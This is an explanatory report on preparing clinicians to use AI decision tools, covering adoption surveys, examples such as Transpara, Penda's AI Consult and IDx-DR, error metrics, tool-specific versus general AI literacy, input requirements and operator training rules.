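# Training Clinicians Before an AI Decision Tool Goes Live

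## AI decision tools and the steps before one is used on patients

An AI decision tool is software that uses a learned model to give a clinician a score, a mark on an image, an alert or a written suggestion about a patient. A learned model is a program that gets its behaviour from past examples, whereas older medical software followed rules that people wrote. A tool's go-live is the day its output first reaches staff caring for real patients. Pre-use training is all the teaching about that tool that staff receive before go-live, or that new staff receive before first using it.

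Most American hospitals now have software of this kind. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals and found that 81% used some form of AI. The most common use was clerical, with 73% of hospitals using AI to draft consultation notes from recordings. But 70% used it to predict how inpatients would fare, 55% to help read medical images and 54% for clinical decision support.

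Individual doctors also report widespread use of AI. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), more than 80% of 1,692 physicians used AI at work, double the share in 2023. Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reports that more than half of physicians in a November survey by Doximity, an online network for physicians, used AI daily. Both figures are self-reported, but usage logs also show growth. Monthly users of OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. About half of their queries concerned clinical decisions, often outside the clinician's own specialty.

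### Three kinds of tool

Image readers are the most common type of regulated AI product. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed about 1,600 AI devices onto the market, with more in radiology than in any other field. Transpara, made by ScreenPoint Medical, reads mammograms, the breast X-rays used in cancer screening. It marks and scores suspicious regions, then uses the highest score to rate the whole examination from 1 to 10. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* explains that the maker treats 1 to 7 as low risk, 8 and 9 as intermediate and 10 as elevated, and that about a tenth of examinations receive each rating. ScreenPoint trained version 1.7 on more than 200,000 mammograms, including over 10,000 with biopsy-confirmed cancers. The company does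 not disclose the detailed training data, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

The evidence for Transpara is unusually good. MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish screening programme, compared reading mammograms with Transpara against the standard practice of having two radiologists read each one. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that readers using Transpara found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard practice, with 44% less reading work.

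A second kind of tool computes a risk score from the patient's electronic record. The Epic Deterioration Index, from the leading American vendor of electronic record systems, estimates which inpatients are about to get dangerously worse. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, connected the index to automatic alerts that summon a rapid response team to the patient's bedside. Pennic (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that deaths fell by 18%. Xi (2026) describes the same result as an association in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*. The study did not randomise patients to the alerts, so it cannot establish that they caused the fall. Scores like this depend on laboratory results and vital signs that staff often enter late or unevenly. *Machine learning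 on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* notes that the scores in common use often detect fewer than a quarter of deteriorations.

The newest kind of AI decision tool is a language model that comments on a diagnosis or a plan. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has one called AI Consult, which Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. Each time an officer finishes typing in an important field of the record, such as the notes, the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer may open or ignore. Red appears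 as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before going on, but the officer still makes the decision.

A Nairobi clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that an infant's heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed, was "something I would have missed on any other day." Korom and colleagues provide stronger evidence in a study of 39,849 visits, funded by OpenAI. Independent physicians rated a sample of the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

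### Hits, misses and false alarms

Testing a tool requires a ground truth, the answer that testers take as correct, such as a biopsy result or an expert panel's label. Getting that answer can take a long time. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* counts cancers found up to 24 months after a negative screen, so the final label for a mammogram that looks clear today can take up to two years.

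Suppose a tool checks 1,000 inpatients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and 50 of them have it. The counts are invented.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool raised a flag | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Tool raised no flag | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the tool flags (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of well patients whom it leaves unflagged (855 of 950, or 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition (40 of 135, or about 30%). A nurse responding to an alert needs the positive predictive value, which falls as the condition gets rarer even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Real programmes produce similar proportions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the interim analysis of MASAI, readers with AI support recalled about 22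 women per 1,000 for further tests and found cancer in about six.

Most tools produce a graded score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the tool raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more ill patients but also flags more well ones. Two sepsis models in the review *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* had very different results. The model by Giannini and colleagues had a sensitivity of 26% and a specificity of 98%. On the imaginary ward above, it would raise 32 flags, 13 of them correct, and miss 37 ill patients. The model by Yang and colleagues had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 64%, so it would catch 45 of the 50 ill patients and raise 342 false alarms. The models differ in more than their thresholds, but a hospital that adjusts the threshold on a single product makes a similar trade-off.

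### From purchase to monitoring

A health provider usually chooses a product, tests it locally, runs it silently, trains its users, goes live and then monitors the tool. The maker builds the model, states its intended use and issues updates. Hospital IT staff connect it to the patient record or the image archive. A clinical lead, a senior clinician who is responsible for the tool in a department, judges the test results, sets the threshold and organises the training. The end users are the doctors, nurses and others who act on the output, and they are best able to report what goes wrong. Penda divided the work similarly. OpenAI supplied the model, the record system's vendor helped Penda's IT team build the tool, the clinical quality team wrote the specifications, and branch managers and respected colleagues coached the users.

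Buyers choosing an AI tool should ask which problem it addresses, whether its performance varies with the scanner or with the patient's sex or ethnicity, and what training users need, according to *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024). Regulatory clearance leaves most of these questions open. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 FDA-cleared devices to a registered prospective trial. Only three of the devices had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission.

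**Local testing.** The hospital runs the tool on its own past cases and compares the results with the maker's figures. Brady and colleagues advise sorting the false alarms, and where possible the misses, into types, so that users know what to expect. Penda's quality and IT teams spent this stage trying to make AI Consult fail. Among other problems, they found that red alerts fired too often over missing details in the patient's history, so they loosened the threshold.

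The next step is **silent running**, in which the tool works on live data but the staff treating the patients don't see its output. This tests the connections, shows how often the tool would flag this hospital's patients, and provides cases for teaching. Penda called this shadow mode and also used it after go-live, when AI Consult ran visibly for half of the clinicians and silently for the other half so that clinic managers could compare the two groups.

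Staff are trained after the tool has been tested locally, because they need to learn the results, and before it goes live, because any mistakes they make after that affect patients. In practice, training starts earlier and ends later than this order suggests. *A comprehensive overview of barriers and strategies for AI implementation in healthcare* (Nair, Svedberg and colleagues, 2024) draws on 38 published cases and 69 interviews. It links training closely to the wider management of change, because staff without new skills return to old routines. It also emphasizes middle managers, because worried staff turn to them first.

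Penda switched AI Consult on for half of its clinicians on 30 January 2025. It gave them training up front and then a month to get used to the tool. Observers sat in at every clinic during that month and found that when many clinicians were online at once, the advice arrived too late to be useful. This fault had not shown up in earlier testing. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

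**Monitoring.** Penda's main measure was the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. After the first month, this share was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the warnings than among those whose tool ran silently, although reviewers found the red alerts generally sound. Up-front training had evidently not been enough to make clinicians act on the warnings. Penda then added weekly coaching by colleagues, showed clinicians their own figures next to their peers', and taught them to write notes during the visit instead of afterwards. The share fell substantially, but it is hard to say how much of the drop was due to the coaching, because the clinicians had also had more practice and a faster tool.

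The software needs monitoring as well as the staff. Brady and colleagues cite an update to a breast-screening product that changed the share of women recalled so much that users had to reset the threshold. Such an update also makes some of the earlier training out of date.

### The clinician as the last check

Brady and colleagues point out that nearly all the radiology tools with regulatory approval support the radiologist's reading rather than replace it, so the user is typically the one who catches a failure before it affects care. AI Consult works the same way. At RWJBarnabas the alert summons the team automatically, but the team still decides what to do at the bedside.

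That check can fail in two ways. Over-reliance is following a tool's advice when it is wrong, as when a radiologist passes a mammogram with a visible mass because the software scored it as low risk. Under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right, as when a nurse dismisses a deterioration alert as another false alarm and the patient collapses an hour later. Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the evidence warrants. For example, a doctor who has good grounds for diagnosing a viral infection may prescribe an antibiotic because a pop-up suggested one. This tendency leads to over-reliance when the advice is wrong.

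Brady and colleagues describe an experiment in which even the most expert mammogram readers did worse when a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category. They also cite the opposite effect, in which physicians rated identical information about a chest X-ray as less reliable when it appeared to come from an AI system rather than a human expert.

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that most reported benefits when clinicians worked with AI. The benefits depended on training, how well the tool fitted the task and clinicians' daily work, and whether clinicians' trust matched the tool's reliability. Few of the studies tracked patient outcomes.

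*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult that did follow patients, but it appeared too late for that review. Among 9,691 patients in 16 Penda clinics, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose clinical officer had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officer did not. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool but was not statistically significant. Notes, diagnoses and treatment plans did improve with the tool.

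In the trial, a panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 918 of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel judged their response justified in only 284. Of the 716 unjustified responses, at most 82 involved advice that was neutral or poor, and at most 195 involved full compliance. That leaves at least 439 cases of under-reliance, in which an officer had sound advice and did not fully act on it without good reason. Training that only warned staff against trusting software would have missed this more common error. However, the panel considered the advice in 42 alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and the officer with the patient was the person who could stop it from being followed.

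## Knowing about AI in general and knowing a particular tool

General AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work and fail that applies to many products. Tool-specific knowledge covers one tool's intended use, inputs, outputs, test results and typical errors in the place where staff use it. A question calls for tool-specific knowledge if its right answer could change when the hospital switches to a competitor's tool. Some answers would change even if the same tool moved to another hospital, because the patients, the person to call when the tool fails, and perhaps the threshold would be different.

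A doctor with a good general knowledge of AI can explain overfitting, which happens when a model learns accidental features of its training examples and so does worse on new patients. The same doctor may not know whether the hospital's mammography tool compares a patient's current images with her earlier ones. If the tool uses only the current images, a low score is not evidence that a shadow has stayed the same size since her last visit.

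| Subject | General AI literacy | Tool-specific knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Why can missing data spoil a prediction? | Does this tool use earlier scans? |
| Patients | Why do models fail on patients unlike those they learned from? | Which patients does this tool exclude? |
| Threshold | What happens to false alarms when the threshold falls? | What score raises a flag here, and who can change it? |
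| Errors | What is a false positive? | What usually causes this tool's false alarms in our department? |
| Failure | Why should a hospital monitor a model after go-live? | Whom do I call tonight if the scores stop arriving? |

For guidance on what pathologists should learn, Vos, Hebeda and colleagues (2025) turned to the radiology literature in *Making Pathologists Ready for the New Artificial Intelligence Era*. That literature recommends teaching basic AI concepts, critical appraisal, and ethical and legal issues, which would help a pathologist with any product. In *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, radiologists at a Swedish hospital that was introducing one AI application had narrower requests. One wanted every user to understand what the system was supposed to do, in what context and why it existed, and another wanted someone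 to show staff "what buttons to press."

### What staff surveys measure

Many clinicians have had little or no training in AI. In the American Medical Association's survey of US physicians in January and February 2026, 27% had received none from any source, and only 11% of the rest had received "a lot." The Royal College of Physicians' *The NHS is fundamentally unprepared for AI* reports that 79% of the UK doctors it surveyed needed training in clinical AI tools and 66% had no access to any. In Switzerland, 88% of medical imaging staff said no specific training was available, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*.

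These figures don't separate the two kinds of knowledge. Physicians in the American survey reported how much training they had received "in AI," so someone who had spent an hour learning a mammography product could give the same answer as someone who had taken a university course on neural networks.

Some staff do not know which of their tools contain AI. In the American Medical Association's survey, 9% of physicians were uncertain which AI uses their practice offered, half the share in 2024. *R-AI-diographers* (Walsh, Stogiannos and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 322 UK radiographers and radiography students in the summer of 2023, and 57% had never used AI "to their knowledge." Some of that 57% may have used it without recognising it. *Artificial intelligence in clinical genetics* surveyed American genetics clinicians, most of whom at first reported never using AI in the clinic. After a tutorial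 describing AI tools in use in genetics clinics, significantly fewer said "never." Their past work had not changed, so some of them had probably been using AI without recognising it and could hardly have known how those tools fail.

Surveys of AI knowledge usually measure how much people think they know. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* (Hwang, Hejazian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 surveys of physicians and trainees published between 2018 and 2024. Only 14 asked about attitudes to a specific application, such as AI for colonoscopy, and the other 101 asked about AI in healthcare generally. Of the 76 surveys that assessed knowledge, 66 asked respondents to rate their own. The other ten counted correct answers, but to statements about what AI is and how people use it. The review estimates that about 20% of physicians and trainees have high AI knowledge. This average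 is of little use because the surveys' results varied so widely and mixed self-ratings with test scores.

More recent work has a similar emphasis. *Clinicians' Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI* (Hudson, Phan and Randall, 2026) found 35 studies of mental health clinicians, only 12 of which covered clinical decision support tools.

Self-ratings are hard to interpret even when they come from people who use AI at work. Sohn, Knill and colleagues (2026), in *ROECSG report*, surveyed 80 radiation oncology staff, recruited mainly through an American professional meeting and mailing list in 2025. Sixty-eight of them used AI, mostly to outline organs and tumours on scans. Respondents rated their understanding of how AI is developed at 3.4 on a six-point scale, and users did not rate themselves significantly higher than non-users. The comparison is weak because there were only 12 non-users,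 but it provides no evidence that daily use improves understanding. Eight of the 68 users were unsure what part AI played in their decisions.

Existing tests of AI knowledge can be very easy. In *Preparing tomorrow's physicians for AI-driven healthcare*, 87% of 154 medical trainees correctly defined AI as "computer systems that simulate human intelligence", where the wrong options included a robot performing surgery. Health workers in two districts of Cameroon did worse on a four-question test in *Healthcare providers' perception and knowledge of the use of artificial intelligence*. Of 494 workers, 261 had used an AI tool in their practice but only 213 passed, so at least 48 had used AI without the general knowledge that the researchers considered adequate. Even a perfect score on such a test would not show that a nurse understood a particular tool, such as an alert on the ward's computer.

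Few surveys ask what staff know about a tool they use. Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026), in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, report one from a Pennsylvania teaching hospital in March 2022. The tool was a sepsis alert that ran on fixed criteria instead of a learned model, but clinicians needed to know similar things about it. It came with an "advisor," a screen that suggested tests and antibiotics. Of the 92 trainees who responded, 80 knew of the alert. Of those 80, 36 did not know how to suppress it, 23 did not know they could open the advisor from it, and 17 did not know the advisor existed.

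Fifty of the 80 trainees complained of too many alerts. Documenting a reason for not treating the patient would have silenced the alert for a while, but this was not shown on the screen, and they would not have learned it from a course on machine learning. Only 14% of the trainees invited took part, and they reported whether they knew these functions but were not tested on using them. Still, people can report more reliably on whether they know how to silence an alert than on how well they understand AI.

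### What clinicians want to know first

Interviews give a better picture of what tool-specific knowledge should contain, because the clinicians are responding to a particular tool. In the best-known study, *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions for prostate cancer diagnosis. The pathologists wanted to know not only the reasons behind each prediction but also, before they started, much more about the model as a whole.

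The pathologists first asked about the AI tool's known strengths and limitations. They also wanted to know how severely it tended to grade borderline tissue, because competent pathologists can disagree about this and a model trained on one group's labels will tend to reproduce that group's habits. Finally, they wanted to know what the developers had designed the model to do best, such as missing as few cancers as possible.

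The pathologists compared all this with what they know about the colleagues they ask for second opinions. They can allow for a colleague's severe grading if they know about it, but they have no such history with a new tool. The need for this information also affected the developers, who changed the model after trying to write training materials for it, according to *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (2021).

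In *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) wrote an introduction to an AI tool and tried the introduction on 12 health professionals, most of them therapists, and four students in Singapore. The tool uses measurements of a stroke patient's joints to judge whether an exercise movement covers its full range, whether it is smooth, and whether the patient compensates with another part of the body, such as the trunk. The introduction explained the tool's purpose, inputs, outputs and test results, as well as the 300 recorded exercises from 15 patients that the developers had used.

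Partway through, the researchers showed each participant the inputs for a new case and asked what the tool would conclude. Three of the 16 predicted all three outputs correctly, nine predicted two, two predicted one and two predicted none. The average was 1.8 correct out of three. Each output had only two possible values, so random guessing would average 1.5.

Participants had also rated their experience with technology such as voice assistants and activity trackers. The occupational therapist with the highest rating got every prediction wrong, and the one with the lowest got every prediction right. Across the group, people with more experience did slightly worse, but the relationship was not statistically significant. A study with one case and 16 participants can't settle much, but on this evidence a hospital would be unwise to excuse its most confident computer users from training.

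Most participants could not tell whether the tool's test results were good enough. The researchers reported them as F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and positive predictive value in a single number. The tool scored 82% for range of movement, 79% for smoothness and 77% for compensation. One participant suggested that 70% to 80% might be enough if a therapist made the final assessment, but that a tool working independently should reach at least 95%.

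Participants wanted something to compare the scores with, such as how often two therapists agree. They asked how the tool did on difficult and borderline cases, how much time it would save, and whether it would help patients. They also wanted to try it for a while before relying on it. Of three ways of explaining the tool's outputs, participants ranked similar past cases as the most useful for a first introduction.

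Both groups thought of the tool as something like a colleague. The pathologists wanted a description of its character in advance, whereas the Singapore participants emphasised getting to know it through repeated use, as they would a new member of the team. A training programme can offer both. These studies recorded what clinicians wanted to know, but neither measured whether the information improved decisions about patients.

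### A list of product-specific requirements

Health Education England, then the body responsible for training the English health service's workforce, took an employer's perspective and listed 20 things that users of a particular AI product should know or be able to do.

Four of these concern governance. Users should know which clinical guidelines apply to the tool and what happens if they use it outside those guidelines. They should also understand who is liable when a wrong output harms a patient, and the legal position of a clinician who follows or ignores the tool's advice, including where the law is unsettled.

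The three implementation requirements are the tool's intended use, including its criteria for including and excluding patients; how to report errors and safety concerns; and any product features that could make the tool less fair to some patients.

The remaining 13 concern clinical use, and nine of them are matters of knowledge:

- whom to contact with questions about the tool
- what harm its false positives and false negatives can do, and how to manage them
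- where it is likely to err, including on unusual patients
- how to record a decision made with its help
- how patients can query such a decision
- what may influence the weight a clinician gives the output, such as experience with the task
- how to interpret any probability or explanation that comes with the output
- how the timing matters, for example whether the output appears before or after the clinician's own assessment
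- what to do when the output contradicts clinical judgement

The other four are skills. Users should be able to weigh the output against everything else they know about the patient, explain the tool and its part in the decision, explain how it uses the patient's data, and discuss its risks and limitations.

The list is strong on practical matters that the pathologists and therapists did not emphasise, such as documentation and liability. It includes the patient's data as something to explain to the patient, but has no item on which data the tool uses to produce its output. It covers the consequences of errors but not how often the tool makes them, in the maker's tests or locally. It also omits the tool's design objective, which the pathologists wanted to know. A department that used the list as its syllabus would need to add these items.

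People interviewed by Health Education England said that most users relied on the product's maker for training, and that no standards or regulations covered what that training should contain. Health Education England warned that many makers were small or medium-sized companies that might lack the resources to teach large numbers of staff at many sites. It recommended that makers and local teams prepare the training together.

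A tool's maker can explain its exclusion criteria, but it doesn't know whom a nurse should call at night in a particular hospital, or how the department wants disagreements recorded. American physicians also have reservations about training by AI companies. When the American Medical Association asked how they would like to receive AI training, only 14% chose this option, the least popular of nine, while 49% chose training on their electronic record system and 39% a live practice environment.

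### A language model with no fixed task

The distinction is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model such as ChatGPT. A clinician can ask it almost anything, so it has no list of excluded patients, no threshold and no single figure for sensitivity. Many doctors use such models without any help from their employer. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence* reports that a quarter of 1,005 British GPs used generative AI in their practice, and 27% of those users asked it to suggest possible diagnoses. About 95% of GPs had no professional training in using these tools at work. A larger British poll, reported in Clinical Services Journal's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work*, found that 11% of GPs used only tools they had obtained themselves. In *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology*, a 2026 survey of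 cancer doctors in Luxembourg, all 25 respondents had used language models, five of them for clinical decision support, and 22 had no formal AI training.

An employer can remove much of the difficulty by deciding in advance exactly what the model will do. Penda's AI Consult runs on a general-purpose model, but Penda decided which parts of the record the model receives, when it comments and what its colours mean. Clinical officers can learn these facts just as radiologists learn a mammography product. The facts describe the whole setup, including the instructions to the model and its connection to the record, so someone at another clinic who typed questions to the same model in a chat window would need to learn different things.

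Even for the chat window, staff should be taught which version of the model they are using, whether it can search the medical literature or only draw on its training, where the text they type goes, and whether their employer allows them to use it. Whether they are allowed to use it is often unclear. Among the 1,005 GPs, 85% reported that their employer had not encouraged them to use generative AI in the previous year, but only 3% reported a ban. So about four in five had neither encouragement nor a ban.

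Trainers cannot teach clinicians a model's error rate without specifying the task. A model may be good at listing causes of a cough and bad at adjusting a drug dose for a patient with failing kidneys, so its results on one task are a poor guide to the other. A department could choose the few tasks for which its staff most often use the model, test each on local cases and teach the results. It would have to repeat the tests when the maker changed the model. For any other task, clinicians most need to know that the department has not tested the tool. They then have to rely on general AI literacy, such as knowing that a language model's false statements can be as fluent as its true ones and that its answer may change when the user rephrases the question.

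### Which to teach first

Chatbots are therefore one reason to begin with general literacy. Another is that many facts about a tool make no sense without it. Kennedy's *Clinicians May Be Unprepared for Widespread CDS Algorithm Integration* reports on a *New England Journal of Medicine* article from the University of Maryland and a Boston hospital. The article argued that doctors must understand probability and risk before they can use an algorithm's predictions, and that most have never had such training. A nurse on the imaginary sepsis ward who mistakes the tool's 90% specificity for the share of flags that are right will expect nine correct flags in ten instead of about three. The Singapore participants who could not interpret an F1 score had a similar problem. General teaching also stays useful longer, since the concepts stay the same when a hospital changes its products.

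The counterargument is that general teaching leaves out facts on which a particular decision may depend, and that staff can learn the necessary concepts from the tool's own figures. Even the journal article recommends that doctors practise by applying algorithms to individual patients and seeing how different inputs change the prediction, which they can only do with a particular algorithm. Being aware of AI also doesn't necessarily make someone able to use it. *Artificial intelligence literacy and associations with thriving at work among nurses* surveyed 1,000 nurses in the Chinese province of Anhui and found one group who reported basic awareness of AI but rated themselves lower at using the tools and evaluating their outputs. These are again self-ratings, so trials that gave doctors a general AI course are a better test of what such a course achieves.

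The argument for general literacy is strongest in medical and nursing schools and in specialist training, where nobody knows which products the students will eventually use. Vos and colleagues propose adding the use of AI to the tasks that trainee pathologists must master before they work unsupervised. A hospital about to go live will have staff with very uneven backgrounds and cannot send them all on a course first, but it can begin the session on the tool with the few concepts they need to understand the tool's figures. Nurses who will answer sepsis alerts, for example, need to understand positive predictive value but not overfitting.

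## Inputs: what the tool sees and what staff must supply

Before using a tool, staff need to know what information it uses and what it doesn't use, because its output can be no better than that information. They also need to know how their own work supplies the information, such as when a nurse photographs an eye, types in a pulse rate or writes down a provisional diagnosis. Some staff who supply information never look at the output. For example, a healthcare assistant who measures blood pressure may not know that a risk score depends on the readings.

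### Two questions about any tool

Staff can better understand what a tool receives by asking what a doctor would consider that the tool does not receive, and which of the tool's inputs the user cannot see.

The inputs are simple for IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous AI test that the FDA allowed onto the market, meaning that no clinician has to interpret the images as well. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the agency's summary of that decision. According to a later FDA summary, also republished by Innolitics, the analysis needs only the photographs. A doctor would also ask how long the patient had had diabetes and whether their sight was blurred.

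| Tool | A doctor would consider, but the tool does not receive | The tool receives, but the user may not see |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Symptoms, years with diabetes, blood sugar control | Fine detail in the photographs that primary care staff cannot interpret |
| A deterioration score | How the patient looks, a relative's worry, readings still on paper | Results that arrived minutes ago, values charted on an earlier shift |
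| Penda's AI Consult | Anything the clinical officer noticed but did not type | The developers' instructions to the model |

If a patient has a low deterioration score but his daughter says he is not himself, the doctor has evidence that the tool lacked and a good reason to act despite the score. If the score is high but the patient looks well, the doctor should first check whether a new laboratory result has come in.

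Knowing the inputs also stops staff from counting one fact twice. A doctor who sees a high score and then notices a fever may feel doubly sure. If the score already includes temperature, the fever adds little, but a concern raised by the patient's daughter is new information.

### Photographs and the people who take them

With IDx-DR, the operator takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. Within seconds, a separate algorithm checks whether the four images are good enough and, if not, whether the problem is the area they cover or their quality. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and may try three more times. If those attempts also fail, the result is "insufficient quality."

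*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested this procedure on 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. The maker funded the study. The operators were existing staff who had to confirm that they had never photographed an eye before. One four-hour session taught them to take images, improve those the software rejected and submit them for analysis. They received no further training during the trial. According to the FDA summary, each operator also had to document successfully photographing ten people.

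These novices got a result for 819 (96%) of the 852 patients who also had a usable expert grading. But only 65% of patients had acceptable images at the first attempt. Another 12% needed one or two retries, and the remaining 24% needed drops. About five in six of those who needed drops then had acceptable images at the first attempt, so an operator has to know when to stop retaking pictures and use drops.

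The trial paper reports 33 patients whose images never passed, while the FDA summary gives both 33 and 38. Ten of these patients had the disease, a proportion at least as high as among everyone else, so staff must not treat a failed test as reassuring. The FDA summary advises that patients who get no result even after drops should see an eye care provider. Of the 73 people whose results the researchers could not analyse, 35 had lenses that were clouded or impossible to grade, compared with about a tenth of the others.

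Who took the images made little difference once they had passed the quality check. In a separate study, three operators photographed 24 people ten times each, using two cameras. For 23 of the 24 people, every set of images that passed gave the same result.

The trial excluded people with blurred vision, floaters or persistent loss of sight, and people who had had retinal surgery or laser treatment. The FDA authorised IDx-DR only for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The software analyses only photographs, so staff must exclude patients who fall outside these limits. According to the FDA summary, IDx-DR may analyse images from only one camera, the Topcon NW400.

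**Missing views.** The experts who supplied the ground truth had photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina as those given to IDx-DR, taken in stereo to show depth. They also had a scan of the retina's thickness, which found swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 patients. The expert readers identified this swelling in the photographs of only six. IDx-DR flagged 16 of the 19, perhaps partly because of other damage in the same eyes.

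IDx-DR detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease, while a nearly identical version detected 97% in a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute part of the difference to views the software lacked and part to the images, which clinic staff took after four hours' training.

Taking fewer images of each eye does not always reduce accuracy much. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) evaluated AEYE-DS, a newer autonomous eye test, in more than 1,200 patients. Innolitics' *K221183* gives results from an earlier study of 531 people. Sensitivity was 95% with two images per eye and 93% with one, and specificity was 89% with two and 91% with one. These differences are well within the margin of error. Operators cannot tell this from the images, so the trainer has to supply the figures.

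A hospital's equipment also matters, which is one reason to test the tool locally. In *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, a radiologist at the Swedish hospital described a test on between a hundred and a thousand cases to see how the application performed on "our patient population, our machines, our settings."

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

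The American operators had instant feedback, eye drops and a trial protocol to follow. Conditions were harder in Thailand. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics using a Google system to look for the same disease. The nurses had previously emailed photographs to a specialist, often several weeks' worth at a time, and typically waited another one to two weeks for an answer. The new system could give one while the patient was still there.

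*Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject poor ones to keep it accurate, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. Nurses lost time retaking or editing pictures, and they resented referring people whose eyes looked healthy to them. Nurses also had to upload the images over slow internet connections, and one said the clinic had seen only ten patients in its first two hours.

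This rejection rate is a share of images, whereas the American figure of 4% is the share of patients who still failed after all permitted retries, so the two are not directly comparable. About a third of the American patients also failed at the first attempt.

Training could have helped with some of this. Nurses can learn to darken a room, to recognise a blurred picture before submitting it, and to explain to patients that a rejected image is not a sign of disease. Training could not speed up an internet connection, give a clinic a room that it can darken, or settle what should happen to a patient after a rejection. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede, a researcher at Google, explains that the team changed the study's protocol for these patients. Instead of referring them automatically, the team had eye specialists review each ungradable image alongside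 the patient's medical records.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a prospective study of 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme, in which retina specialists checked every image as a precaution. The programme referred 32% of patients, but some referrals were for ungradable images or poor eyesight rather than retinopathy. Google later licensed the model to partners in Thailand and India, as Hagen reports in *Google licenses AI diabetic retinopathy model to partners in India, Thailand*. By then it had supported more than 600,000 screenings, according to HIT Consultant.

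### What American rules require of eye-test makers

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it created a new class of device, "retinal diagnostic software," and set conditions for it. One risk it listed was that operators would fail to supply images of the necessary quality. As of August 2026, eCFR's *Title 21*, the US government's online copy of the regulations, requires the maker to provide "a training program with instructions on how to acquire and process quality images." The maker must also test how the programme affects users' performance and describe in the labelling how user training affects the device's performance.

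These conditions match those in the 2018 decision, and the online text lists no amendment since January 2022. They are unusually direct in treating the operator as part of the device's performance. However, they set no minimum length or pass mark for the training, and they govern what the maker supplies, not whether new employees at each clinic complete it.

Training programmes have varied in length. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* describes an early deployment in 2016, in which an Australian practice trained two nurses over one to two weeks. The trial protocol *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI* sets out two days of training for operators, with hands-on practice and competence checks. Each project used a single programme, so they cannot show whether longer training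 produces better images.

*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a successor to IDx-DR that uses a handheld camera and takes one image per eye. The images have less contrast and show less of the retina. Staff who learned on the earlier desktop camera would need to learn to take images again.

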